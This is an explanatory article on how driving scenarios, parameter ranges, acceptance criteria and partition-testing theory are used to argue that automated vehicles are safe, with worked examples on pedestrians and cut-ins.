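# From single driving scenarios to a whole operational domain: generalisation and traceability in automated-vehicle safety

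## How driving scenarios are used to argue that an automated vehicle is safe

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task for sustained periods, including steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The car industry grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and a system counts as an ADS from Level 3 upward. At Level 3 a person in the vehicle must still be ready to take over, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system has to cope with its own failures. Before a vehicle with an ADS goes into service, its developer has to be satisfied that it is safe enough, and usually has to satisfy an authority too. Much of the evidence comes from scenarios, which are descriptions of particular traffic situations that engineers can analyse, simulate or stage on a test track.

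In one scenario, a vehicle drives down a city street lined with parked cars, a pedestrian steps out from between two of them, and the vehicle stops in time. The developer learns from this test that the system can detect a person who appears suddenly and can brake hard enough. But the decision to deploy covers a year of driving in that city, which will include many other pedestrians near parked cars, some shorter, some running, some in the dark, as well as cyclists, roadworks and ambulances that have nothing to do with the test.

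### The terms, applied to one street

Most of the working definitions come from the standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022).

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developer designed the system. For the vehicle on this street, it might be city roads with a limit of 50 km/h, by day or night, without snow. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, writes an ODD as a list of statements that are either true or false at a given time and place. The worked example has three: the road is a motorway, no pedestrian is present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. A developer with that ODD would have little reason to run the parked-cars test. The operational domain is the set of conditions the vehicle meets in service, which may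 not match the ODD. For example, people sometimes walk on motorways, and snow may fall in a city where the ODD excludes it.

ISO defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that lead from one to the next. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. Here the first scene has the vehicle approaching and the pedestrian out of sight behind a van, and the step off the kerb is an event. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses "scenario" for a quantitative description, with actual speeds and distances, and "scenario class" for a qualitative description that covers many similar scenarios, such as "pedestrian emerges from between parked cars".

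A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's behaviour. On this street, the hazard is late braking. Late braking on an empty road harms nobody, so a hazardous event is a hazard that occurs in a scenario where it can lead to harm, in this case with a pedestrian already in the lane. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a camera that stops sending images. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by systems that work as built but still fall short, because the specification left something out or the technology is not good enough. For example, the camera may work while the software fails to recognise a child whose lower half is behind a bumper.

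Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In the parked-cars scenario, it therefore depends on how often people step out, how often the ADS then brakes too late, and how fast the vehicle is moving when it hits them. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer has taken safety measures, such as a lower speed beside parked cars and a better camera. ISO has developers evaluate residual risk separately for known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and it is harder to evaluate for the unknown ones.

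These standards generally aim for the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO defines as risk judged unacceptable in context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers cannot test against that definition directly, so an acceptance criterion states how much residual risk is tolerable, either as a number or as a qualitative rule. For the parked-cars case, a developer could require fewer than one injured pedestrian per so many million kilometres, or require the vehicle to stop wherever a competent and careful driver would have stopped. Specialists disagree a good deal about whether to judge safety by totals, as in the first criterion, or by single events, as in the second. ISO adds a validation target, the value a developer uses to argue that it has met the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given number of hours.

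The safety case combines all this into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) sets out what a safety case contains, which depends on the kind of requirement. Where a regulation fixes a specific measurable limit, such as a following distance, the developer can supply a table of tests with a pass or fail for each and explain how it chose them. A general requirement, such as causing no collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable, needs an argument as well. Someone stepping out from between parked cars is surely foreseeable, but whether a given collision with that person was preventable depends on details that the scenario has to specify much more exactly.

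### From a sentence to a single test

Menzel and colleagues introduced the usual three levels of scenario description in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), after finding that developers used the word "scenario" for things that differed widely in abstraction. In *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues trace how practice then drifted from the original definitions and propose tighter ones.

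A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words: "The vehicle drives along a city street with cars parked on the right. A pedestrian steps out from between two of them and crosses." Engineers use this form early on, when they are looking for hazards and need people from several disciplines to agree on what situation they are discussing.

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. If there are *n* parameters with ranges *V*₁ to *V*ₙ, the logical scenario is the space *V*₁ × … × *V*ₙ of all their combinations, and each point in that space is one possible way for the situation to go. The developer may attach probabilities to the ranges, or add conditions that link parameters, such as a lower top speed for smaller children. A concrete scenario picks a single value from every range. With illustrative numbers, the parked-cars example looks like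 this:

| Parameter | Logical scenario (range) | Concrete scenario (value) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the vehicle | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| Distance ahead at which the pedestrian comes into view | 5–40 m | 20 m |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 0.5–3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Height of the pedestrian | 0.9–2.0 m | 1.2 m |
| Gap between the parked cars | 0.5–3 m | 1 m |
| Light at street level | 5–50,000 lux | 15 lux |

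The right-hand column describes a child moving at walking pace under street lamps. Adding a pass/fail rule, such as no contact, turns this description into a test case that a team can run on a track with a dummy or in simulation.

The outcome depends heavily on the exact parameter values. Suppose the ADS needs half a second to detect the child and start braking, and then slows at 7 m/s². From 40 km/h it stops in about 14 metres, roughly 6 metres short of the child. From 50 km/h it needs about 21 metres and is still doing roughly 11 km/h when it reaches the child. If the child appears only 5 metres ahead, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers more than that distance before it starts to brake, and a human driver with the same half-second delay would do no better. One logical scenario therefore contains easy passes, narrow failures and collisions that braking could not prevent at that speed.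 Testing all of it is not feasible, because even ten values for each of the six parameters make a million combinations.

Neurohr and colleagues also distinguish two uses of the term "concrete scenario". The first refers to what engineers can fix before a test, which is only the starting scene and the rules by which the other actors move. They cannot fix what the ADS will do, since the test is meant to find that out. The second refers to the full course of events, with every position at every moment, which exists only after the test. Anyone comparing a test with a recorded street incident needs to know which of the two is meant.

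A fourth form, the abstract scenario, came later and falls between the functional and the logical. It consists of constraints written in a formal language, and a program finds situations that satisfy them. For this street, the constraint could be that a person enters the lane while a parked vehicle blocks the ADS's view, regardless of where the cars are or which way the person walks. Interest in this form grew as developers moved to urban driving, where listing a parameter for everything becomes unwieldy.

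### Why testing moved from miles to scenarios

Vehicle makers had long relied on driving far enough without serious trouble to support a statistical claim about the rate of trouble. But serious crashes are rare, so this takes many miles. If crashes occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). For a crash-free record to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, that chance has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/λ miles. For an illustrative benchmark of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the developer needs about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test vehicles that each cover 100,000 miles a year would take thirty years, and a major software change during that time would make it doubtful that the earlier miles still counted as evidence.

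In their 2020 review of the field, *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues called distance-based testing infeasible from Level 3 upward and treated scenarios as the state of the art. The objection to distance-based testing applies to proving safety before deployment. The miles that a large fleet accumulates in service can still be useful.

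The alternative was to derive tests from a manageable number of scenario classes, since most of the miles in an endurance drive were thought to be uneventful and teach little. Two research projects, PEGASUS in Germany and the European ENABLE-S3, developed this into a process. Engineers collect scenario classes from expert knowledge and recorded traffic, attach safety requirements to each, derive and run concrete tests, and use the results in a safety argument. Neurohr and colleagues cautiously called scenario-based testing a "possible enabler" and went through the process step by step, listing assumptions that still needed evidence. One is that a small change in the parameters produces only a small change in behaviour, which is hard to assume when the vehicle's perception relies on machine learning.

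PEGASUS largely left urban traffic to its successor, VVM (Verification and Validation Methods), a publicly funded German project coordinated by Bosch and BMW. According to the project's *VV Methods Safety Assurance Position Paper* (2024), VVM aimed to reduce the unlimited variety of urban traffic to a large but finite set of logical scenarios that represents the operational design domain, and to move as much testing as possible into simulation. The project concludes that its approach can "convincingly prove" the safety of an automated driving system. That conclusion is strong given that the project says its argumentation concepts "are not fully formalized", and it depends on whether the finite set of scenarios covers the domain.

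In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) backed a parallel project called SAKURA, whose results fed into ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, issued in November 2022. METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022) describes the procedure as a loop. The developer sets a safety target, such as outperforming a competent driver, and the ranges to test. The developer then identifies the critical scenarios within those ranges, tests them and compares the results with the target. If the vehicle misses the target, the developer revises the system and starts again. To find the critical scenarios, engineers sort the possible sources of danger by whether they affect recognising, judging or operating. In the parked-cars case, the van that blocks the view affects recognising, and a wet road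 that lengthens the stopping distance affects operating.

METI presents this as a way to derive scenarios "without omission". The standard also has an annex on random testing to discover unknown critical scenarios, which suggests that its drafters expected the method to miss some. The standard's scope is also narrower than its title. The framework in the published text (ISO, 2022) applies to limited-access highways, so it does not cover the street with parked cars.

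At the United Nations, the working party on automated vehicles combined scenarios with other evidence in its New Assessment/Test Method. The method has five pillars: virtual testing, physical testing on a proving ground, real-world testing on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures and safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in service. The first three use scenarios. As Op den Camp and de Gelder point out, the working party supplied the framework but not the tools to carry it out, which projects such as theirs have been trying to provide. The approach has since become part of binding rules. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global regulations for these systems, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, track testing and real-world trials among the evidence that manufacturers must provide.

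### Generalisability and traceability

Anyone relying on a safety case wants two properties from it. The first is generalisability, the degree to which a finding holds beyond the cases that produced it. The stop from 40 km/h matters mainly for what it implies about other speeds, pedestrians and streets. According to *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), a compelling argument about the whole ODD needs more than tests of individual scenarios. It also needs a way to describe the relevant set of scenarios and to measure how much of it the test drives covered.

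The second is traceability, the ability to follow a safety claim back to the events, hazards, requirements and assumptions it rests on, and forward again. In *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance*, Nolte and Maurer (2025) argue that engineers need to see how the properties of a vehicle's parts affect the whole, because parts that were each approved separately can still make an unsafe vehicle. ISO 26262 requires developers to trace hardware and software safety requirements to the corresponding designs, while ISO 21448 describes traceability as "desirable" but sets no specific requirement for it.

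Suppose one of the vehicles hits a child beside a parked van a year after launch. With a traceable safety case, investigators can start from the claim that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk in this city and work back to the parked-cars class, the ranges in the table, the assumed number of children on such streets, the braking requirement and the runs that tested it. If they find the error in the range for the pedestrian's height, they can then trace every other claim that used that range.

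## Reasoning about single events and reasoning about totals

After an automated vehicle hits a child beside a parked van, investigators can ask whether the automated vehicle drove acceptably. They can also ask whether the whole fleet has injured more people per million miles than the developer allowed for. The answers may well differ, because a fleet with very few crashes can still have caused one that a careful driver would have avoided.

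The usual terms for these two kinds of judgement come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sorts the company's acceptance criteria for driving behaviour along five dimensions, one of which is the level of aggregation. The other four are the potential severity of harm, whether the vehicle started a conflict or responded to one, the capability at issue (obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions), and whether the system is working normally or in a degraded state.

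A criterion is event-level if it lets the developer reason about one instance of behaviour in a particular situation, as in a case study. It is aggregate-level if it allows reasoning only about many events together, for example through rates with confidence intervals. A developer who has a verdict on every event can also count the failures and calculate a rate. But a rate alone does not show which events went badly, and if the developer estimated it by extrapolation, there may be no complete list of the events it covers.

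Waymo's early record can be analysed in both ways. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo's vehicles had 20 contacts, none with a reported injury, in their first million miles without a supervising employee on board. At the aggregate level, the rate is 20 contacts per million miles. If contacts occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 31, and a record of no injuries is compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 3 per million miles. At the event level, an analyst examines what the vehicle did in each contact and whether it should have acted differently.

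Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, make a similar distinction between "global" criteria, which concern overall performance measured statistically, and "scenario-based" criteria, which concern the risk in particular scenarios. Their terms do not quite match Waymo's. A limit on the collision rate across all encounters with parked cars would be scenario-based for Loba and colleagues, but aggregate-level under Waymo's definition because it is a rate. Loba and colleagues leave the connection between global and scenario-based criteria to later work.

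### When the two judgements disagree

Favarò and colleagues present the possible outcomes as a two-by-two matrix. Both examples below for the mixed cells are hypothetical cases from *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor.

| | Acceptable in total | Unacceptable in total |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in each event | The fleet injures fewer people than human drivers would, and it stops for emerging pedestrians wherever a careful driver could have. | Other drivers run into the back of the vehicles and take the blame every time, but this happens twice as often as it does to human drivers. |
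| Unacceptable in some events | Pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolled through a stop sign. | The vehicles run red lights and injure more people than human drivers would. |

A theory is needed only where judgements about single events and judgements about totals disagree. The stop-sign case, which Koopman and Widen based on a Tesla recall, illustrates Favaro and colleagues' warning that relying too heavily on totals can conceal unacceptable risk in individual events or scenarios. Koopman and Widen also imagine a fleet that halves total deaths while every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. They concede that such clear-cut outcomes are unlikely.

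The school-bus case, though, is objectionable mostly because of the pattern. A developer could find that pattern without examining any single crash, by calculating a separate rate for children near school buses, which would be an aggregate measure. Koopman (2024) accordingly defines risk in terms of a loss "or pattern of losses". His example is a Tesla recall linked to an investigation of 956 crashes and 29 deaths, which involved a driver-assistance system rather than an ADS. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots". A matrix with only two levels has no separate place for them.

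Whether the rear-end crashes pass depends on the standard that the developer applies to each event. Every crash passes if the standard is legal fault, but some would fail if it is the driving of a competent human, since Koopman and Widen suspect that vehicles often get hit because they brake for no reason that the driver behind can see. Even a fleet that braked faultlessly in every crash could injure too many people in total if it spent most of its day on streets where pedestrians step out too close for any driver to stop.

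### Four distinctions that cut across this one

Single events and totals can each be analysed before or after release. Waymo, for example, predicts an aggregate collision rate per million miles before it approves a release. The crash rates on its public website are also aggregate, but they come from vehicles in service, and the company presents them as retrospective validation. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) complains that people often confuse analysis before deployment with analysis after it.

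A lagging indicator, such as a collision count, measures harm that has already happened, while a leading indicator measures hazardous behaviour that could lead to harm. The number of times a fleet follows too closely per thousand miles is both a leading indicator and an aggregate one.

Whether a measure is aggregate is a separate question from whether it is quantitative. Waymo has a criterion for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists under which experts assess the system's aggregate performance qualitatively, while the 11 km/h at which a braking vehicle reaches a child is a number about one event. Favarò and colleagues' 2025 paper can confuse readers on this point because it introduces aggregate measures as "quantitative statistical estimates" and contrasts them with "principled measures" for single events.

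The last distinction is between ethics based on duties and ethics based on outcomes. An engineer who asks whether braking or swerving would have injured fewer people in a particular crash is reasoning about a single event, but only in terms of outcomes.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Suppose a group of tests contains 20 scenarios in which another road user causes a conflict. The ADS does better than a model of an attentive human driver in 12, equally well in 6 and worse in 2. If each better result counts as +1 and each worse result as −1, the group scores +10 and might pass. Waymo grades groups of scenarios roughly this way in its collision avoidance testing. Waymo staff have labelled comparisons with this driver model differently. In 2023 Favarò and colleagues described the testing criterion as aggregate, while Victor, in the slides *Carefully managing risk as we scale*, put a comparison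 with the same model under the heading "event-level".

Both labels make sense if the level describes the criterion rather than the data. Comparing the ADS with the model in one reconstructed crash gives a verdict on that crash, whereas a minimum score for the group gives a verdict only on the group, which can pass despite the two scenarios in which the ADS did worse. Engineers can still look up those two scenarios, so a result under an aggregate criterion can sometimes be traced to individual events.

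Near misses can also be analysed individually or counted towards totals. When a test driver takes over to prevent a crash, Waymo simulates what would have happened otherwise, and 29 of the 47 contacts in the data it released in 2020 came from such simulations. According to VentureBeat's *Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 18 accidents over 20 months*, engineers examined each simulation for faults they could correct and added it to a library of future tests. Waymo also used the results to calculate overall performance figures. In such figures, a developer might count a near miss as 0.3 of a collision if 3 out of 10 simulations of it end in contact, although no event on the road corresponds to that fraction.

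Compliance with traffic rules can be assessed both for single events and in aggregate. Favarò and colleagues (2025) use it as an example of a measure for single events, and whether a vehicle stopped at a given stop sign is a question about one event. But Waymo's criterion for rule compliance also compares the rate of violations with a target, and that rate combines many judgements about single events. A developer who sets the target at one failure per 10,000 stop signs expects some failures without having approved any particular one. If the target is zero, a single violation is enough to miss it, so the difference between the two levels disappears.

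*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes applying rules first and risk estimates second. If the system breaks a prescriptive rule in any test, it fails and the evaluation ends. If it breaks none, the assessors estimate its risk and compare that with the tolerable level.

One crash sometimes halts a whole fleet. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, suspended its operations after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, and Favarò and colleagues report that single events have also blocked or restricted deployments at Waymo. The crash rate is unlikely to be the reason. If a fleet has had 50 injury crashes, one more over the same distance raises its rate by 2%, which would seldom change anyone's view of the total.

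A company might stop the fleet because the vehicle's behaviour in that crash was unacceptable in itself, which is event-level reasoning. It might also stop because the crash exposed a fault that every vehicle shares. Koopman and Widen point out that a defective software update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. A company that stops for this reason is using one event as evidence about many future ones, so it is reasoning about the total even though no rate has changed much.

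### Whether the choice is a false one

In 2025 Favarò and colleagues wrote that debate about driverless vehicles had often centred on a "false choice" between aggregate measures of safety and measures of acceptable behaviour in single events. They argue that a developer needs both kinds of measure to determine whether residual risk is acceptable, and that presenting them as rivals has hindered understanding. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems, manufacturers must show that a system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios and during the ADS lifetime". This also seems to require attention both to particular situations and to the risk that accumulates over years of driving.

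The claim is correct as far as evidence goes, but it is less clear who was presenting the two as alternatives. The Waymo paper cites Koopman and Widen at the words "false choice", but they do not defend an either/or. They hold that automated vehicles must cause less total harm than human drivers, but that this is not enough, and they add further requirements, including that the vehicle should almost never drive negligently. They do accuse the industry of typically arguing only from the expected fall in deaths.

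Even if both kinds of evidence are necessary, there is also the question of how to combine them. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman describes safety as satisfying several constraints, with acceptability coming before any optimisation. On that view, a good total cannot make up for a failure on another constraint. Waymo instead weighs its criteria together, giving none formal priority.

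The Waymo authors also reject a philosophical version of the contrast, which links totals to utilitarianism and single events to deontology. Utilitarians choose whatever produces the most benefit, or the least harm, for everyone affected. Deontologists judge an action by whether it respects certain duties, even when breaking them would produce a better result. The Waymo authors argue that opposing the two kinds of measure in this way misrepresents what people in the debate think, and that a more holistic approach resolves the conflict.

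Reasoning about totals is not always utilitarian. Koopman and Widen describe a utilitarian argument for accepting more deaths in the short term if this brings a much safer technology sooner. In 2017 the German government's ethics commission on automated driving was stricter, stating that licensing is not justifiable unless the systems promise less harm than human driving. Some utilitarians would reject this criterion, although it also concerns totals. A 2020 European Commission report held that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. This demand is more about fairness than the best overall result, but checking it requires harm rates for each category.

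The comparison with ethics is still partly relevant, however. A developer who adds up harms treats a death avoided on one street as compensation for a death caused on another, and utilitarians and deontologists disagree about whether that is permissible, which is one of the main disputes between them. The German commission refused to offset one life against another in an unavoidable crash, although it left some room for reducing the number of people hurt. Courts do not offset lives either when they decide guilt. Koopman and Widen point out that saving 1,000 lives does not entitle someone to commit a homicide.

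The disagreement becomes practical in the stop-sign case. Two people could know the exact crash rate and every detail of each death and still differ about what to do while engineers work on a repair. A utilitarian who has counted all the consequences, including any loss of public trust, might keep the vehicles running because pedestrian deaths are down by 90%. Someone who thinks the company has a duty not to operate vehicles it knows will roll through stop signs would withdraw them at once. The Waymo paper states in a footnote that it is not meant to dismiss the complexity of the moral questions, and its holistic approach has no fixed rule for a case like this one.

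## From one tested case to a class of similar cases

The vehicle that stopped for a child at 40 km/h has passed one test. Its developer will want to claim that it can handle pedestrians who step out from between parked cars. That claim assumes that the vehicle will either pass every scenario in this class or fail every one, a premise that is easy to leave unstated.

Cases in the same class do not necessarily have the same outcome. *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) defines a class by the details it leaves open, without mentioning outcomes, and a class can be as broad as "heavy rain".

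The parked-cars class does not satisfy the premise, since the vehicle stops in time from 40 km/h but not from 50 km/h. The developer can still safely predict from the 40 km/h run that the vehicle would stop in time from 45 km/h, because the run left nearly 6 metres to spare and each extra km/h adds only about 0.6 metres to the stopping distance. This prediction depends on the spare distance and on braking distance changing smoothly with speed, and a result recorded only as "pass" includes neither.

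Neurohr and colleagues warn that perception based on machine learning may not change so smoothly. If a different coat delayed detection of the child by another half second, the vehicle would travel a further 5.6 metres before braking and use up almost the whole margin.

### What software testers found out about classes

Software testers faced this problem long before the car industry did, since most programs have too many possible inputs to try them all. In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into classes and tries one or a few from each. In random testing, the tester draws inputs from the whole range without regard to classes. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) treats scenario-based testing as a form of partition testing, because logical scenarios divide up the operational design domain, and treats driving to accumulate miles as random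 testing.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class homogeneous if all its inputs succeed or all of them fail. One test per class would then be enough, but they show that establishing such classes amounts to proving the program correct, which would make the tests unnecessary. For example, "all encounters in which the vehicle stops in time" is a homogeneous class, but nobody can tell which encounters belong to it without already knowing how each one ends.

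*Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) shows the same difficulty in driving. It counts two runs as equivalent if they satisfy exactly the same properties, such as "no collision", so a tester can check whether they are equivalent only after both runs. To plan tests, it groups scenarios by the routes vehicles take through a junction. It also treats each type of junction separately, assuming that a vehicle's behaviour at one junction has little influence on its behaviour at the next.

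Overlapping classes cause a further problem. A left turn in heavy rain belongs to both "left turns" and "heavy rain", so the left turns cannot all pass if the heavy-rain scenarios all fail. Unless every scenario in both classes has the same result, at least one class must be mixed, containing both passes and failures.

Testing by class can still be useful when the classes are mixed. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared it mathematically with random testing. A common measure is the chance that a set of tests finds at least one failure. If a fraction θ of all inputs fail, *n* random tests find a failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. In partition testing, each class has its own failure rate θᵢ and receives *n*ᵢ tests, so the probability is 1 − ∏(1 − θᵢ)^*n*ᵢ. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 concrete scenarios fail and the developer can afford two tests,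 one for each class:

| Sizes of the two classes | Where the 10 failures lie | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No classes, random testing | Anywhere | 1.99% |
| 10 and 990 | All in the class of 10 | 100% |
| 10 and 990 | All in the class of 990 | 1.01% |
| 500 and 500 | All in one class | 2.00% |
| 500 and 500 | Five in each | 1.99% |

A good division makes success certain, while a bad one does only about half as well as ignoring the classes. The last two rows illustrate Weyuker and Jeng's theorem that partition testing never does worse than random testing when the classes are equal in size and each gets the same number of tests. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) surveys later work that extended the theorem to unequal classes. A tester who doesn't know where the failures lie has to allocate tests in proportion to class size to be sure of doing at least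 as well as random testing. For classes of 10 and 990, this means 99 tests in the large class for every one in the small class.

The guaranteed gain over random testing is modest. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues on programs with deliberately planted errors, using equal-sized classes with one test in each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. Hamlet and Taylor's simulations suggest that the large gains come from classes that concentrate failures, and that making classes more uniform helps surprisingly little. They recommend "suspicion testing", which puts extra tests where trouble is likely, such as in code changed late in the design. A vehicle developer who suspects that low sun and dark clothing confuse the camera could give that combination its own class.

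*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. But finding faults is a different aim from showing that few remain. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that one successful test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 4.6 million successful tests, drawn to match how people use the program.

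*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* considers scenarios better suited to finding faults and miles driven better suited to deciding on acceptance. It allows for exceptions to both. In particular, developers can estimate residual risk from scenario tests if they use information about how often each scenario class, and each combination of parameter values within it, occurs on the road.

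The developer can answer the objection that real classes are never homogeneous by sampling the class instead of assuming that its cases are alike. If 300 runs, drawn independently and in the proportions found on real streets, produce no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the vehicle fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. This claim holds even if the class is mixed, but it is weaker than one based on homogeneity because it doesn't identify the encounters in which the vehicle might fail. Those could all involve small children at dusk. Doing the same for 100 classes takes 30,000 runs, which is feasible only in simulation.

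Cheng and Yan (2021), in *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, keep the premise but make it provisional. Experts propose a class, which stands as long as all the available tests in it agree. When a new test disagrees, the engineers split the class. For example, if the vehicle passed at 40 km/h and failed at 50 km/h, they would split the parked-cars class by speed and could run further tests to locate the boundary. The method's weakness is that a class with only three tests can easily stand for lack of a counterexample.

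### A pedestrian who crosses beside the crosswalk

A class can also mislead when the vehicle does exactly what its designers specified. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, analyse a vehicle that approaches a T-junction in a German city. There is a marked crosswalk just before the junction, and a pedestrian wants to cross. They describe the intended behaviour by means of facts, such as "pedestrian is detected", and rules based partly on the German traffic code:

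- If the vehicle detects both the crosswalk marking and the crosswalk sign, the crosswalk is valid.
- If a pedestrian is near the crosswalk, the pedestrian intends to use it.
- If a pedestrian intends to use the crosswalk and the vehicle is approaching it, the vehicle stops at the crosswalk.

A vehicle that follows these rules stops for pedestrians at the crosswalk. Salem and colleagues then change one detail and have the pedestrian cross the road between the vehicle and the crosswalk, too far from the markings to count as near them. The second rule no longer applies, so the vehicle continues at its target speed. It may hit the pedestrian even though every sensor and computer is working as intended, because the people who wrote the rules did not consider pedestrians who cross outside the crosswalk.

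No number of successful tests with pedestrians on the markings would reveal this, because none of them varies the one detail that matters. The phrase "pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk" could easily cover both cases, so a developer who relied on it would put them in the same class. Writing the behaviour as explicit rules at least lets an engineer find the rule responsible.

To show how a developer might estimate this risk, Salem and colleagues assume a fleet of 1,000 automated vans in Berlin, each operating 22 hours a day, for a total of about 8 million operating hours a year. They also assume that each van has three near misses with pedestrians at crosswalks per year and that one in 3,000 of these is fatal. The fleet would therefore kill one pedestrian a year, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour.

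For comparison, they use a record of one pedestrian killed at a Berlin crosswalk in the six years from 2006 to 2011. Dividing one sixth of a death per year by their estimate of the hours people drive in Berlin each year gives 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. The fleet's rate is about 270 times as high, so the fleet fails the criterion that an automated vehicle should pose less risk than human drivers.

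One of the printed inputs does not fit this result. The paper gives the annual distance driven on Berlin's roads as 8.623 million km and the average speed as 24 km/h. That makes about 359,000 hours, but the paper uses 359 million. With 359,000 hours, the human rate would be 4.64 × 10⁻⁷, nearly four times the fleet's, and the vans would pass. The printed distance is almost certainly too low by a factor of 1,000, since 8.623 billion km gives the paper's result. Also, at the same average speed, the 1,000 imaginary vans alone would cover about 190 million km a year, 22 times the printed total for the whole city.

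Even the corrected figures only illustrate the method, and Salem and colleagues call them rough estimates. The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that one near miss in 3,000 is fatal. If it were one in about 800,000, the estimates for the vans and the human drivers would be equal. The analysis concerns people hit several metres before the crosswalk markings, and it is also unclear whether a Berlin record of deaths "at crosswalks" would include them.

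As a remedy, they propose that the vehicle use the traffic context as well as a pedestrian's position to infer whether the pedestrian intends to cross. They write that this change to the specified behaviour would effectively eliminate the hazardous event "in our scenario catalog (of two scenarios)". The qualification is important because a pedestrian who starts to cross and then turns back would need a separate analysis.

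### What a choice of parameters leaves out

Developers often build logical scenarios from recorded traffic by replacing the recorded values with ranges, and they must choose which details become parameters. A recording of a cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead, contains the positions of both vehicles over time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, describes a cut-in mainly by the initial speeds of the two vehicles and the sideways speed of the one cutting in. In this model, that vehicle's forward speed stays constant. If the real driver braked halfway through the lane change, the test does not include the braking.

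De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, developed a way to check whether such omissions matter. They simulate a detailed version and a parameterised version of a recorded scenario, then compare the pass/fail results. Recall is the share of failures in the detailed version that also occur in the parameterised version. Precision is the share of failures in the parameterised version that also occur in the detailed one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. If 100 detailed scenarios fail, and the parameterised versions reproduce 50 of those failures and add 10 false ones, recall is 0.5, precision is 0.83 and the F1 score is about 0.63.

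Their data came from drone videos of German motorways. They selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs (in which the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one) and 482 cases in which the vehicle ahead braked hard. None of the recordings contained a collision or near-collision, so they simulated each case at ten following distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds behind the other vehicle. They used four driver models, some of which anticipate danger earlier than others. A run failed if there was a collision, if the time to collision fell below one second, or if avoiding a collision would have required very hard braking.

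For cut-ins, adding the other vehicle's acceleration as a parameter improved the match. Assuming an instantaneous lane change generally made the match much worse, because the driver model then had less time to react and failed cases it would otherwise have passed. Four or five parameters obtained by statistically compressing the recorded motion usually gave the best match.

In the cut-out scenarios, the results depended strongly on the driver model. For the two models that anticipate danger earliest, a version with constant speeds and an instantaneous lane change had an F1 score of almost zero because it missed so many failures. When the vehicle ahead braked, parameters like those in Regulation 157 also performed poorly in most comparisons, again mainly because they missed failures. Describing the scenarios with five compressed parameters worked best throughout.

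In the braking scenarios, every parameterisation achieved a perfect score for one driver model under two of the criteria. However, that model failed 4,819 of the 4,820 detailed runs, so almost any parameterisation would have reproduced the result.

De Gelder and Op den Camp conclude that the right parameters depend on the type of scenario, the system and the pass/fail criterion. Parameters that worked for one system may therefore not suit another. Missed failures are the greater danger because they make the class look safer than it is. False failures can lead a manufacturer to make a safe system unnecessarily cautious.

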